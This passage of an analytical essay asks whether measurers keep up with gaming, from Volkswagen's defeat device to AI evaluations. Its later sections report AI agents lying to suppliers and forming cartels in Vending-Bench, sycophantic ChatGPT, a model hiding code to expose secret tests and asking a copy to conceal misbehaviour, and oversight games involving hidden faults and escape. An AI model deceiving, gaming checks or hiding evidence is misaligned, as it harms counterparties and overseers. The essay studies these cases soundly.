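Checking was fairly easy once researchers measured deaths directly. The difference in deaths was so large that a trial would need only about 400 patients per group to detect it, and it appeared within a year, so relying on heartbeats had shortened doctors' wait by less than a year. When a programme's real outcome takes ten years, people are much more tempted to rely on a surrogate and much more likely to act on a bad one for a long time.

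### What would have happened anyway

Even a result that arrives promptly and is easy to see may be hard to attribute to a cause. For example, companies offset their emissions by buying carbon credits, each of which stands for one tonne of carbon dioxide that would have entered the atmosphere without a particular project.

Suppose the managers of a forest project forecast that without it, farmers and loggers would clear 1,000 hectares. They clear 200, so the project earns credits for saving 800. But in similar forests with no project, only 300 hectares were cleared over the same years. The project therefore saved only about 100 hectares, and seven out of eight credits are for forest that would have survived anyway. A satellite can measure the 200 hectares precisely, but the error is in the forecast of 1,000, which can't be observed because it describes what would have happened without the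 project.

*Systematic Assessment of the Achieved Emission Reductions of Carbon Crediting Projects* (Probst et al., 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects with 51 studies of similar work that earned no credits. The projects had received credits for almost a billion tonnes of emissions, about a fifth of all credits issued up to then. The paper estimated that less than 16% of the projects' credits represented real cuts in emissions. The share was 68% for projects destroying HFC-23, an industrial waste gas, but 25% for preventing deforestation and 11% for supplying cleaner cooking stoves. The paper found no statistically significant reduction from wind farms in China, presumably because developers would have built most of them anyway.

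West and colleagues (2023) studied 26 forest projects in six countries. They compared each project with a mixture of unprotected areas, weighted to resemble the project area before the project began. They found that most projects had not significantly reduced deforestation. Verra, which certifies many of the carbon credits such projects sell, disputed the method. The result is open to argument because it depends on which areas count as similar.

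These studies show that outsiders can catch a bad estimate of what would have happened without the project, but they came after companies had bought the credits and claimed the reductions. A certifier could avoid some of the problem by basing credits on what happens in comparison areas over the same years, instead of on a forecast that the project's managers help make.

Researchers sometimes disagree even when they have identical data. In *Observing Many Researchers Using the Same Data and Hypothesis Reveals a Hidden Universe of Uncertainty*, Breznau and colleagues (2022) gave 161 researchers in 73 teams the same international survey data and asked them to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. Each team chose its own countries, years, survey questions and statistical models.

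The teams produced more than 1,200 estimates of immigration's effect on support. About 58% were not statistically distinguishable from zero, 25% were significantly negative and 17% were significantly positive. The teams rejected the hypothesis in 61% of their conclusions, supported it in 26% and held in 13% that the data couldn't test it. Breznau and colleagues recorded more than 100 of the teams' analytical decisions, but those decisions and the researchers' expertise and prior beliefs together explained less than 5% of the variation in the estimates.

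Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele replied that the estimates were consistently small, so the teams disagreed less about the size of the effect than about its statistical significance. A government could reasonably conclude that immigration has no large effect on support in these data, but the estimates would not help a supervisor decide whether a particular immigration policy did slight good or slight harm. Borjas and Breznau later found that teams whose members favoured immigration tended to report more positive effects, so the result of a check may depend partly on who does it.

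Randomization removes many of these choices. Durkin and colleagues note that other researchers reanalysed the third-grade results from Tennessee with a different statistical model and got comparable findings. A lottery had already chosen the comparison group, so the researchers didn't need to argue about which children belonged in it. No government can run such a lottery for a country's level of immigration, and even if several did, researchers would have dozens of countries to compare instead of thousands of children.

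### Code that developers write and software that people use

Companies record almost everything programmers do, so software might seem a much simpler case. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers to find out how much AI tools had increased their output. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that complete whole tasks on their own.

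To estimate what developers would have done without an AI tool, they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Developers working at the same time would have been an unreliable comparison, because many might have been using AI privately. But with matches from a year earlier, any general change since then could look like an effect of the tool. Before adoption, adopters had followed the same trend as their matches, which is evidence against a large bias. Adopting Docker, a popular tool that doesn't use AI, was associated with a lasting increase of only about 23% in commits, the sets of changes that developers save as they work.

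Commits rose by an estimated 180% among developers using all three generations of AI tools. Lines of code rose about 17-fold, but the number of projects they worked on rose by only 50%, and the number of releases (the finished versions they publish) by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller increases to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. An evaluator who used commits to measure finished software would have overstated the effect sixfold.

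Demirer and colleagues then looked at whether people used the extra software. New iPhone and iPad apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before the middle of 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total use of each month's new apps, which they estimated from ratings in the first three months, did not rise. Total downloads of new Android apps and of new Chrome extensions did not rise either. The share of new iPhone and iPad apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%.

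These results arrived quickly and came from very large samples, but their cause is still unclear. The new apps may be worse, or they may be just as good but harder for users to find among so many others. Demirer and colleagues say they can't tell which from their data. Ratings and downloads are also only indirect evidence of quality, and they leave out the software that companies write for their own use, where AI tools may have been more or less valuable.

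Under Catalini and colleagues' formula, checking should be easy here because latency is short, but nobody yet knows how much the tools have benefited software users.

### Which outcomes people can check

People can check an outcome well when it arrives within months or a few years, is large compared with ordinary variation, and somebody can arrange a fair comparison. Deaths in the heart-drug trial met all three conditions, as does the effect of many training courses on employment in the first year or two. An official can establish these results without understanding why a drug or a course works, and Leike's side of the argument depends on this being possible. Some of these checks require thousands of people and a lot of money, so they are much harder than checking a sudoku, but they can finish in time to affect the next decision.

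Other outcomes are just as measurable but arrive too late to guide the decisions that depend on them. Examples are sixth-grade scores in Tennessee, nine-year employment in Riverside and the job-training agency's ten-year earnings. Wentworth's side is right that nobody can check such a result when a new proposal is being considered. But a government that runs similar programmes for decades can use old results to judge new proposals, and a surrogate index makes this systematic. The index works best for actions that resemble past ones, so it helps the checker less when an optimizer proposes something new.

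Waiting does not settle some outcomes, even among competent people. One example is the effect of immigration on support for social policy, at least with the data the 73 teams had. The effect of a reform that a whole country adopts at once is often another. Forest carbon credits come close, because people can measure the trees and still disagree about the baseline. These cases support the sceptics most strongly. A randomized rollout can make part of a reform's effect easier to check, but only if it happens before the whole country adopts the reform.

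## Who has moved faster in practice

People who measure an outcome can fall years behind even when it is quick to measure, because few people measure the outcome itself when a proxy seems fine. For example, portable instruments can detect nitrogen oxides in a car's exhaust within seconds, but for decades regulators approved cars by running them on rollers in a laboratory, following a published schedule of speeds.

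### Volkswagen's laboratory tests

In 2008 Volkswagen began selling diesel cars in the United States with software, later known as a defeat device, that detected laboratory emissions tests. It used signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which hardly moves when a car is on rollers. The software ran the full emission controls during a test and weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted pollution at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

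Researchers found the problem by accident. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, hoped to persuade European regulators to be stricter by showing that manufacturers could build clean diesels. In 2013 it paid West Virginia University well under $100,000 to drive three diesel cars around California with portable emissions instruments. Two Volkswagens emitted roughly 5 to 35 times the limit, while a BMW generally stayed within it.

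The university published its results in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled cars that December to update their software. California's regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still emitted too much. Regulators threatened to withhold approval for Volkswagen's 2016 models, and in September 2015 the company admitted what it had done. The admission came seven years after the first sales but only about two and a half years after the first drive with portable instruments.

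Regulators could have tested cars on the road sooner. In 1998 seven makers of truck engines settled with the US government over engines that passed the laboratory test but polluted far more on the highway. The settlement led West Virginia University to develop portable testing equipment, and regulators began to use on-road tests for trucks, but they didn't routinely extend them to cars. In 2011 the European Commission's own scientists reported that diesel cars were emitting several times the limit on the road. The Commission was already working on a road test when the scandal broke. The test became compulsory for new models in September 2017 and for all new cars two years later.

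The new road test has largely worked. Roadside measurements in European cities show much lower nitrogen oxide emissions from diesels approved under it than from earlier ones. But the test covers only a certain range of temperatures and driving conditions, and it did nothing about the older cars already on the road.

Nobody had noticed the harm itself, because the owners' cars ran well, the pollution was spread over the whole population, and no doctor could have traced a resulting death to a Volkswagen. Barrett and colleagues (2015) estimated in *Impact of the Volkswagen Emissions Control Defeat Device on US Public Health* that the excess emissions up to 2015 would cause about 59 early deaths in the United States.

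### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

In 1996 Chicago's public schools began using test scores to decide whether pupils in certain grades could move up a year, and put schools with low reading scores on probation. Some teachers changed their pupils' answers. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for these teachers in records from 1993 to 2000.

Jacob and Levitt searched for classrooms that showed two signs of cheating at once. The first was a large rise in scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year, which is suspicious because pupils tend to keep most of what they have really learned. The second was a strange pattern of answers, such as the same run of answers on many pupils' sheets, or pupils who got hard questions right and easy ones wrong. Honest classrooms can show either sign, but if 5% of them showed each one, and the signs were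 unrelated, only one in 400 would show both. Jacob and Levitt found far more classrooms with both signs than chance would explain, and estimated that serious cheating took place in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year.

In spring 2002 the school district let them test the method. The district retested about 120 classrooms a few weeks after the first test and kept teachers away from the answer sheets. In the suspect classrooms, scores fell by more than a year's worth of learning on average. Classrooms that had also made large gains, but with ordinary answer patterns, kept them. The method could therefore distinguish good teachers from cheats, which a limit on how fast scores may rise could not have done. Levitt and Dubner write in *Freakonomics* (2005) that the district dismissed about a dozen teachers and that cheating fell by more than 30% the following year.

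This was a clear success for the measurer, and it cost little because the district already had the answer sheets. But cheating had gone on since at least 1993, so the check came at least nine years late. Other districts were also slow to copy it. In 2011 state investigators in Georgia reported that 178 educators in Atlanta had been involved in cheating, some of it dating back to 2001.

The method also detects only one way of gaming the tests. In a later study of Chicago, Jacob found that younger pupils' scores rose sharply on the high-stakes test, with no similar gain on a low-stakes state test. Schools placed more pupils in special education and moved teaching time away from science and social studies. Checking answer sheets would not reveal any of this, because the pupils had given those answers themselves.

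### Search rankings and product reviews

Search engines revise their measures much more often than school districts or car regulators do. They rank pages by signals of quality, and website owners adjust their pages to match those signals. Owners put a lot of this effort into product reviews because of affiliate marketing, in which a site earns a commission when a reader follows its link and buys something. The site can earn the commission even if no one there has tried the product.

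For their 2024 paper *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues spent a year tracking the results of 7,392 product-review searches on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Most of the high-ranking reviews used affiliate marketing, and a significant share were outright spam, as 404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* reported. In a general sample of the web, only a small share of reviews used affiliate marketing. Pages with more affiliate marketing tended to have simpler text.

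Ranking changes, especially Google's, helped against spam, but only temporarily. *Google search result quality getting worse due to 'SEO spam'* (2024) quotes the researchers' conclusion that search engines "seem to lose the cat-and-mouse game". Google objected that product reviews are a narrow sample of what people search for. The study also couldn't show how much spam there would have been without the updates. If spam would otherwise have filled the first page, keeping it at a steady level is a success, even though the effect of each update seems to fade.

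Spammers have advantages that Volkswagen lacked. They can see within days or weeks whether a change has raised a page's ranking, and can start again under a new address if Google removes the site. Volkswagen risked its whole business, and the scandal has cost it more than €30 billion.

### Tax shelters

Tax authorities sometimes notice a scheme quickly and still struggle to stop it. In the late 1990s, American accountants and lawyers sold wealthy clients schemes that created artificial losses. In one version, a client buys an option for $1,000,000, sells a nearly identical one for $990,000, and puts both into a partnership. He then counts the $1,000,000 as his investment and ignores the offsetting obligation from the option he sold. When he leaves the partnership, he claims a loss of about $990,000, although he has risked only $10,000.

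In December 1999 the Internal Revenue Service issued a notice against a shelter called BOSS. By August 2000 it had to issue another against a group of variants that became known as Son of BOSS, including the one above. The agency announced in 2005 that it had collected more than $3.2 billion from over 1,100 investors. Judges had long been able to reject transactions with no real purpose apart from saving tax, and Congress wrote that principle into statute in 2010. Such a broad rule covers variants nobody has invented yet, but courts have to decide each case and honest taxpayers face more uncertainty.

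| Case | First known gaming | Detection | New check | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen diesels | 2008 | Road measurements in 2013, admission in September 2015 | EU road test for new models, September 2017 | Much lower emissions from newly approved diesels |
| Chicago school tests | 1993 or earlier | Retests in spring 2002 | Analysis of answers, with retests, 2002 | Cheating fell by more than 30% in a year, but other ways of raising scores remained |
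| Product-review spam | No clear date | By 2021 | Google's first product-review update, April 2021, and many later ones | Temporary improvements in the year-long study |
| BOSS tax shelters | Late 1990s | December 1999 | Notices in December 1999 and August 2000 | More than $3.2 billion collected by 2005, and a general rule in statute in 2010 |

In the Volkswagen and Chicago cases, most of the delay came before anyone looked. After that, it took between a few months and four years to get a check that worked. With search spam and tax shelters, measurers knew about the gaming early but struggled because optimizers could switch to a variant. Checks lasted longest when they measured something close to the real outcome, such as exhaust on the road or what pupils could do under supervision.

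### Gaming that nobody has found

Any such table omits gaming that is still undetected, which makes measurers look faster than they are. Suppose half of all schemes are detected after two years and half after twenty. A researcher studying schemes that began in the past ten years would find only the first half and conclude that detection takes two years.

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) estimate in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* that only about one corporate fraud in three comes to light in normal times. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen failed in 2002, after the Enron scandal, its clients had to hire new auditors and came under unusually close scrutiny. The researchers compared how often frauds came to light at these companies and at others. Their estimate assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If close scrutiny also misses some frauds, the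 share that normally comes to light is even lower.

Corporate fraud is illegal, and investors who lose money have reason to look for it. Legal gaming that harms people who never learn of it, such as the applicants who lose jobs to trainees, may well be discovered less often.

### Simulated tax schemes and flaws in legislation

People devised the schemes described so far, but software can also search for them. In *Detecting Tax Evasion*, Hemberg, O'Reilly and colleagues (2016) built a model in which tax schemes and audit rules evolve together. Each scheme is a series of transactions between partnerships and their owners. Each audit rule is a score sheet that assigns points to events an auditor can observe, and a high total makes an audit likely. Schemes that save tax and attract few points survive and produce slightly altered copies, as do score sheets that give high totals to schemes that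 evade tax.

They tested the model on a known scheme called iBOB. Suppose a partnership owns a building that cost $120,000 and is now worth $200,000, so selling it would produce a taxable gain of $80,000. One partner instead sells his share to a family trust that promises to pay him years later, which postpones the tax on that sale. The partnership can then raise the building's recorded cost to match the price of the share, so selling the building produces little or no taxable gain.

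In the simulation, neither side won permanently. Once the score sheets detected the common schemes, other schemes spread and the score sheets changed again, so the results rose and fell in cycles. For example, if auditors began looking for promises of later payment, schemes with a different form of payment would have the advantage.

This resembles what happened with BOSS and Son of BOSS. But the simulation can't show which side would be faster in practice, because the programmers decided how often each side could adapt. A simulated audit rule can change in every generation, while a real one may need a new statute. The simulation also calculated the exact tax due on every scheme, which is fairly realistic for tax but would be impossible for the ten-year effect of a training course.

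*Legal Zero-Days* (2025) tests whether AI models can find serious flaws in law more generally. In computer security, a zero-day is a flaw that attackers can use before the software's makers know about it. The paper's main example is from Australia, whose constitution bars citizens of other countries from sitting in parliament. In 2017, several politicians discovered that they held a second citizenship, often through a parent. The High Court disqualified five of them that October, including the deputy prime minister, and the government temporarily lost its majority.

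The models had to read legislation and find a flaw that legal experts knew was there. They succeeded between 1.85% and 10% of the time. The paper concludes that the immediate risk may be limited, although the few successes show that AI systems can sometimes find such flaws.

The result dates from August 2025, so it is a poor guide to newer models. An attacker also needs only one useful flaw and can try thousands of times. At a success rate of 10%, 22 independent attempts at the same kind of problem have a 90% chance of at least one success. But the attacker would have to recognize the correct answer among about 20 wrong ones, and attempts by the same model are unlikely to be independent.

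### Models trained to please an audience

AI systems can also learn harmful ways to score well without anyone asking for them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen and Llama, to compete for simulated audiences. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign messages for real candidates and social media posts about real news articles. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, simulated 20 people, who each compared two messages, explained their reactions and chose one.

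El and Zou first trained each model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They measured success by how often a trained model beat its untrained version, so 50% means no improvement. They used a separate AI system, GPT-4o, to check the messages for false or harmful claims. The table gives results for the second method.

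| Task | Model | Contests won against the untrained version | False claims before training | False claims after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

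Most of the changes were in the direction El and Zou feared, even though they had told the models to be truthful. One trained model claimed that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed a death toll from at least 78 to 80. Populist language also became more common in the election messages, and on social media, so did encouragement of unsafe behaviour.

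The paper's summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training runs. The run with the 6.3-point gain had a 5.7% rise in misrepresentation, while the 14% rise came from a run that gained 5.9 points. The summary's election figures also combine different runs. The gains reported as sales are increases in the share of contests won, and the simulation included no purchases.

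The percentage increases make some small changes look large. The biggest, a 189% rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts, was an increase from about 17 posts with false claims in 1,024 to about 49. In sales, Qwen's misrepresentation rose although its sales hardly improved. On social media, Llama became more popular while its disinformation fell. Training for popularity often increased deception in these experiments, but deception doesn't seem to have been necessary for success.

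El and Zou also showed pairs of Llama's product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the simulated audience predicted human preferences for these pitches. The test didn't measure how people would react if the product described as silicone arrived and was made of something else.

Anyone who could compare a message with its source could easily find the false claims. The simulated customers saw only the messages, so an invented feature could only help the seller. Real shoppers could return a case made of the wrong material, but a voter who believes a false claim about a candidate may never learn that it was false.

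### Agents judged by their bank balance

El and Zou's models wrote single messages, whereas Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a whole business. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and operates a simulated vending machine for a year. It looks for suppliers, some of whom try to cheat it, negotiates by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. It is told to maximize profits and that it will be "judged solely" on its final bank balance.

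Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes three models released shortly before the test in September. All three deceived suppliers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had paid by about 21% and told a new supplier that its previous one had charged those amounts. In another run, it told a competing supplier that it paid $1.00 per soda when it paid $1.35, and the supplier matched the false price. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol kept goods that suppliers had forgotten to charge for. xAI's Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that its policy was to hide duplicate shipments, and it refused most refunds.

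Profit was not simply related to honesty. GPT-6 Astra, which never lied, had the highest average profit at $15,515. GPT-6 Sol averaged $14,428, Grok 4.7 $10,537 and Opus 5.5 $9,235. At least in this simulation, an agent told to care only about money can evidently make a lot of it honestly. In the earlier illustration of a large search, harmful actions mattered only if the optimizer chose them, and these models differ considerably in what they choose.

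Successive versions of Claude also show how hard it is to know whether bad behaviour has gone. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had formed price cartels and lied about paying refunds. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, only fixed prices, and did so less often. The deceptive tactics returned in June. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies so that it could control the competitor's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, the model formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

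The next model, Opus 5, proposed or joined cartels in all six of its games against other agents. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in one contest OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the one to suggest a minimum price, and then soon sold below it. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about 30 times in September and rejected it each time, but it still lied to suppliers. These ups and downs resemble the tax simulation's cycles, though they may have a different cause. Andon Labs can see how each version behaves but doesn't know what Anthropic changed in training, and it runs each model only a handful of times.

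Andon Labs can also detect lies that a real supplier couldn't. It counts a false price as a lie only if the agent had the true figure available when it wrote the message, or if the agent's recorded reasoning shows it made the number up. The supplier who matched the false price of $1.00 had neither kind of evidence.

The simulation may not show how a newer model would behave in a real business. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recognized that it was taking a test and recalled details from the published paper. It suspected that failing suppliers were traps and that complaints were exam questions. It placed only small orders, so it missed bulk discounts, and it finished twelfth. Volkswagen's software had to recognize an emissions test before it could behave differently during one. An agent that recognizes a simulation might be more honest there than in a real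 business, or less honest because it believes nobody is being hurt.

### An update that lasted four days

A failure in ChatGPT provides field evidence, because hundreds of millions of people used the product. On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT at the time. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

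OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. Among other changes, the company had begun to reward the model in training when users gave its answers a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a good one. Each change had looked helpful when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

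The update generally did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI decided to trust the test and trial results over their impressions. None of the tests required before release measured sycophancy.

By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem. On Monday, four days after the release started, it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gives the company's audience as 500 million people a week, so very many people may have used the faulty version even in that short time.

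OpenAI responded much faster than any institution in the table. Users could see the flattery in single answers and post examples online, and OpenAI was watching their reactions and still had the previous version ready. A school district or tax authority can rarely restore the system it had a week earlier.

The case also weakens the idea that measurers fall behind mainly because they haven't thought of a harm. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, and its former safety researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the company's published rules for its models already had a section against it. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could stop a release.

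OpenAI promised to add such tests and to treat behaviour problems as a reason to delay a launch. That August, it reported that the share of sycophantic replies, on prompts designed to produce them, had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6% with GPT-5. This suggests that the new check was useful, although OpenAI both designed the test and trained the model. The episode provides little evidence about slower harms, such as people gradually becoming more dependent on a model's advice.

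### A score that depends on who counts as cheating

Sometimes an evaluator detects gaming quickly but still can't fix the measure. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June and found a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

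METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using a forbidden strategy instead of solving the problem. In one task, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
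|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond METR's reliable range |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* equates 270 hours with nearly seven full-time weeks of work. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates a robust measure of the model's abilities.

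Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for avoiding the problem. Excluding it leaves METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the range becomes so wide. All three treatments also count any cheating that METR didn't detect as honest success.

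METR had to rely instead on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the general trend in AI. It judged from these that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, but METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

METR found the visible misbehaviour partly reassuring, because it suggests that people would also notice more dangerous tendencies. OpenAI had shared internal incidents with METR and had avoided training the model on its written reasoning, since such training would have put pressure on the model to hide its intentions. In some of those incidents, though, the model had tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR would be more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model might have learned to evade detection. It adds that an outside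 test before release can't settle whether that has happened, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

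## Whether AI helps the checker as much as the optimizer

Measurers can also use the kind of AI system that METR struggled to measure. A public agency could use one to turn thousands of case files into data, rerun an old analysis, or look for flaws in a plan. If AI saves measurers as much work as it saves optimizers, measurers might keep up. But checking an outcome also involves waiting, which AI doesn't shorten.

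### The part of checking that is not work

Suppose the job-training agency needs a year of staff time to design a study and analyse its data, with a ten-year wait in between. If AI cut the staff time to almost nothing, the check would take about ten years instead of eleven. If AI did the same for the redesign work of a provider that spends three months redesigning a course and three months waiting for its placement rate, the provider would go from two rounds a year to about four.

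AI can help a little with the wait. It could search old records for early results that predicted later earnings, which would help build a surrogate index, or it could forecast the ten-year result of a new course. The agency would still need ten-year results from earlier courses to know whether to trust the forecasts.

Analysing data faster with AI doesn't reveal what trainees would have earned without a training course. AI might find a better comparison group in the records, but no such group exists if every district started the course at the same time. Analysis alone also can't settle whose gains should count for more.

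### Critics of summaries and code

AI can help people find flaws. OpenAI has tested Christiano's argument that people can confirm flaws they would not have found themselves. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders and colleagues trained language models to criticize summaries. People who saw the criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't, and larger models wrote more helpful criticisms. But even large models seemed able to detect some flaws that their criticisms left out, and people can't confirm a flaw that nobody has described.

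In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to point out bugs that contractors had inserted into programs. The model caught more bugs than contractors who reviewed code unaided. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. It also reported bugs that didn't exist, but contractors who worked with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone and made fewer false reports.

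False objections matter more when flaws are hard to confirm. Suppose 5% of plans have a serious flaw, and a critic objects to 80% of the flawed plans and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 plans, it objects to 40 flawed ones and 190 sound ones, so only about one objection in six is right. A programmer can check 230 objections to code by running it, but an agency has no such test for claims about earnings in ten years.

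These experiments used critics about as capable as the systems they criticized. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, asked what happens when the overseer is less capable. They had language models play four games between an overseer and an opponent trying to defeat it, and rated the players as in chess. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

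1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about one game in eleven.

Which side gained more from greater general ability depended on the game. In a debate, where a judge reads two opposing arguments and picks the correct side, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters gained almost nothing. In another game, one model hid a fault in a program and another inspected the code. Ability helped the attacker more than the inspector, mainly because more capable attackers were more likely to write a hidden fault that worked. When the fault did work, they were no better than less capable attackers at getting it past the inspector.

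Engels and colleagues also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so a chain of five steps, each with a 90% chance of success, works only 59% of the time. They estimated success rates in four games for a final system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability. Even with the best number of steps, the rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for a social deduction game, 10.0% for hidden faults, and 9.4% for a simulated escape from an AI company. The debate rate is close to chance, since a judge who guessed between the two sides would be right half the time.

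The ratings come from models available by early 2025, and a newer model might play differently. Somebody can also establish who won these games, which isn't possible for most policies. In the hidden-fault game, the attacker even has to supply an input that triggers the fault.

### Checking published social science

Social science is closer to the outcomes in question. Checking a published study often begins with rerunning its analysis on the original data, which costs about $365 per study on average at ten leading economics journals. That estimate appears in *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether AI could help with such checks.

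In one experiment, 288 researchers were randomly assigned to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to reproduce selected results from a published study, look for errors in its code and data, and propose further tests. Some teams used no AI, and others used ChatGPT however they liked. A third group, the AI-led teams, had to leave the work to ChatGPT and couldn't read the study or its code themselves.

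| Type of team | Reproduced the results | Major errors found per team | Minor errors found per team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 94% | 1.70 | 1.00 |
| AI-assisted | 91% | 0.74 | 1.40 |
| AI-led | 37% | 0.23 | 0.69 |

Researchers assisted by ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors (those that could affect the study's claims) as human-only teams did, while the differences in minor errors were within the range of chance. The experiment used GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, so the AI-led results are weak evidence about current systems. The AI-assisted results are more worrying, because these researchers could have ignored ChatGPT and worked as the human-only teams did. A better assistant might remove the problem, or people might rely on it even more.

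Newer systems are much better at rerunning an analysis. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents data and code from 54 studies, with 221 tasks in total. Anthropic's Claude Code completed 93.4% of the tasks correctly and OpenAI's Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every task right for 78% of the studies. These rates are probably higher than they would be on ordinary papers, because the researchers had left out studies whose results they couldn't reproduce by hand, except for a few with missing data.

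Ten tasks were impossible because the necessary data or code was missing, and both Claude Code and Codex recognized all ten. When the agents also had the published paper, Claude Code's success on these tasks fell to 63.3% and Codex's to 90%, because they tended to copy the expected number from the paper.

Alizadeh and colleagues then added an instruction to prefer analyses that matched the published results, and Codex's success fell to 60%. They also blame the instruction for Claude Code's score of 70%, but Claude Code had done slightly worse when given the paper without the instruction, so seeing the published results seems to have lowered its score. An auditor could avoid much of this problem by withholding the paper's results until the agent has reported its own.

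Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) set a harder task in *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 the data, the paper and a specific claim from each of 180 studies, and the model had to write its own analysis. It produced a usable estimate of the effect for 169 studies. It reached the published conclusion in 80% of these, but its estimate was within 0.05 standard deviations of the published one in only 24%.

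Human researchers had reanalysed 82 of the same studies. The model agreed with the published conclusion in 95% of these and the humans in 83%. The model's effect sizes correlated at 0.46 with the published ones but only 0.11 with the humans'. A good checker should disagree with a published result that is wrong, so the model's higher agreement rate doesn't show that it was more accurate. Holtdirk and colleagues point out that the humans could choose their own approach, while the model had to test the paper's claim. They recommend using such systems to screen studies, with experts making the final judgement.

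Neither of the newer studies repeated the search for coding errors, in which people without AI had their clearest advantage.

### Agents that search for a significant result

The agents that rerun an analysis can also search for one that gives the desired result. If there is no effect, an analyst who runs one test chosen in advance will get a statistically significant result 5% of the time at the usual threshold. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four leading agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. To match those rates, an analyst would have to run between 15 and 76 independent tests and report the best result.

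The request invited a search, so these aren't error rates for ordinary use. Behaviour also varied between models. When the researchers asked for the most statistically compelling result in data from a well-known minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable.

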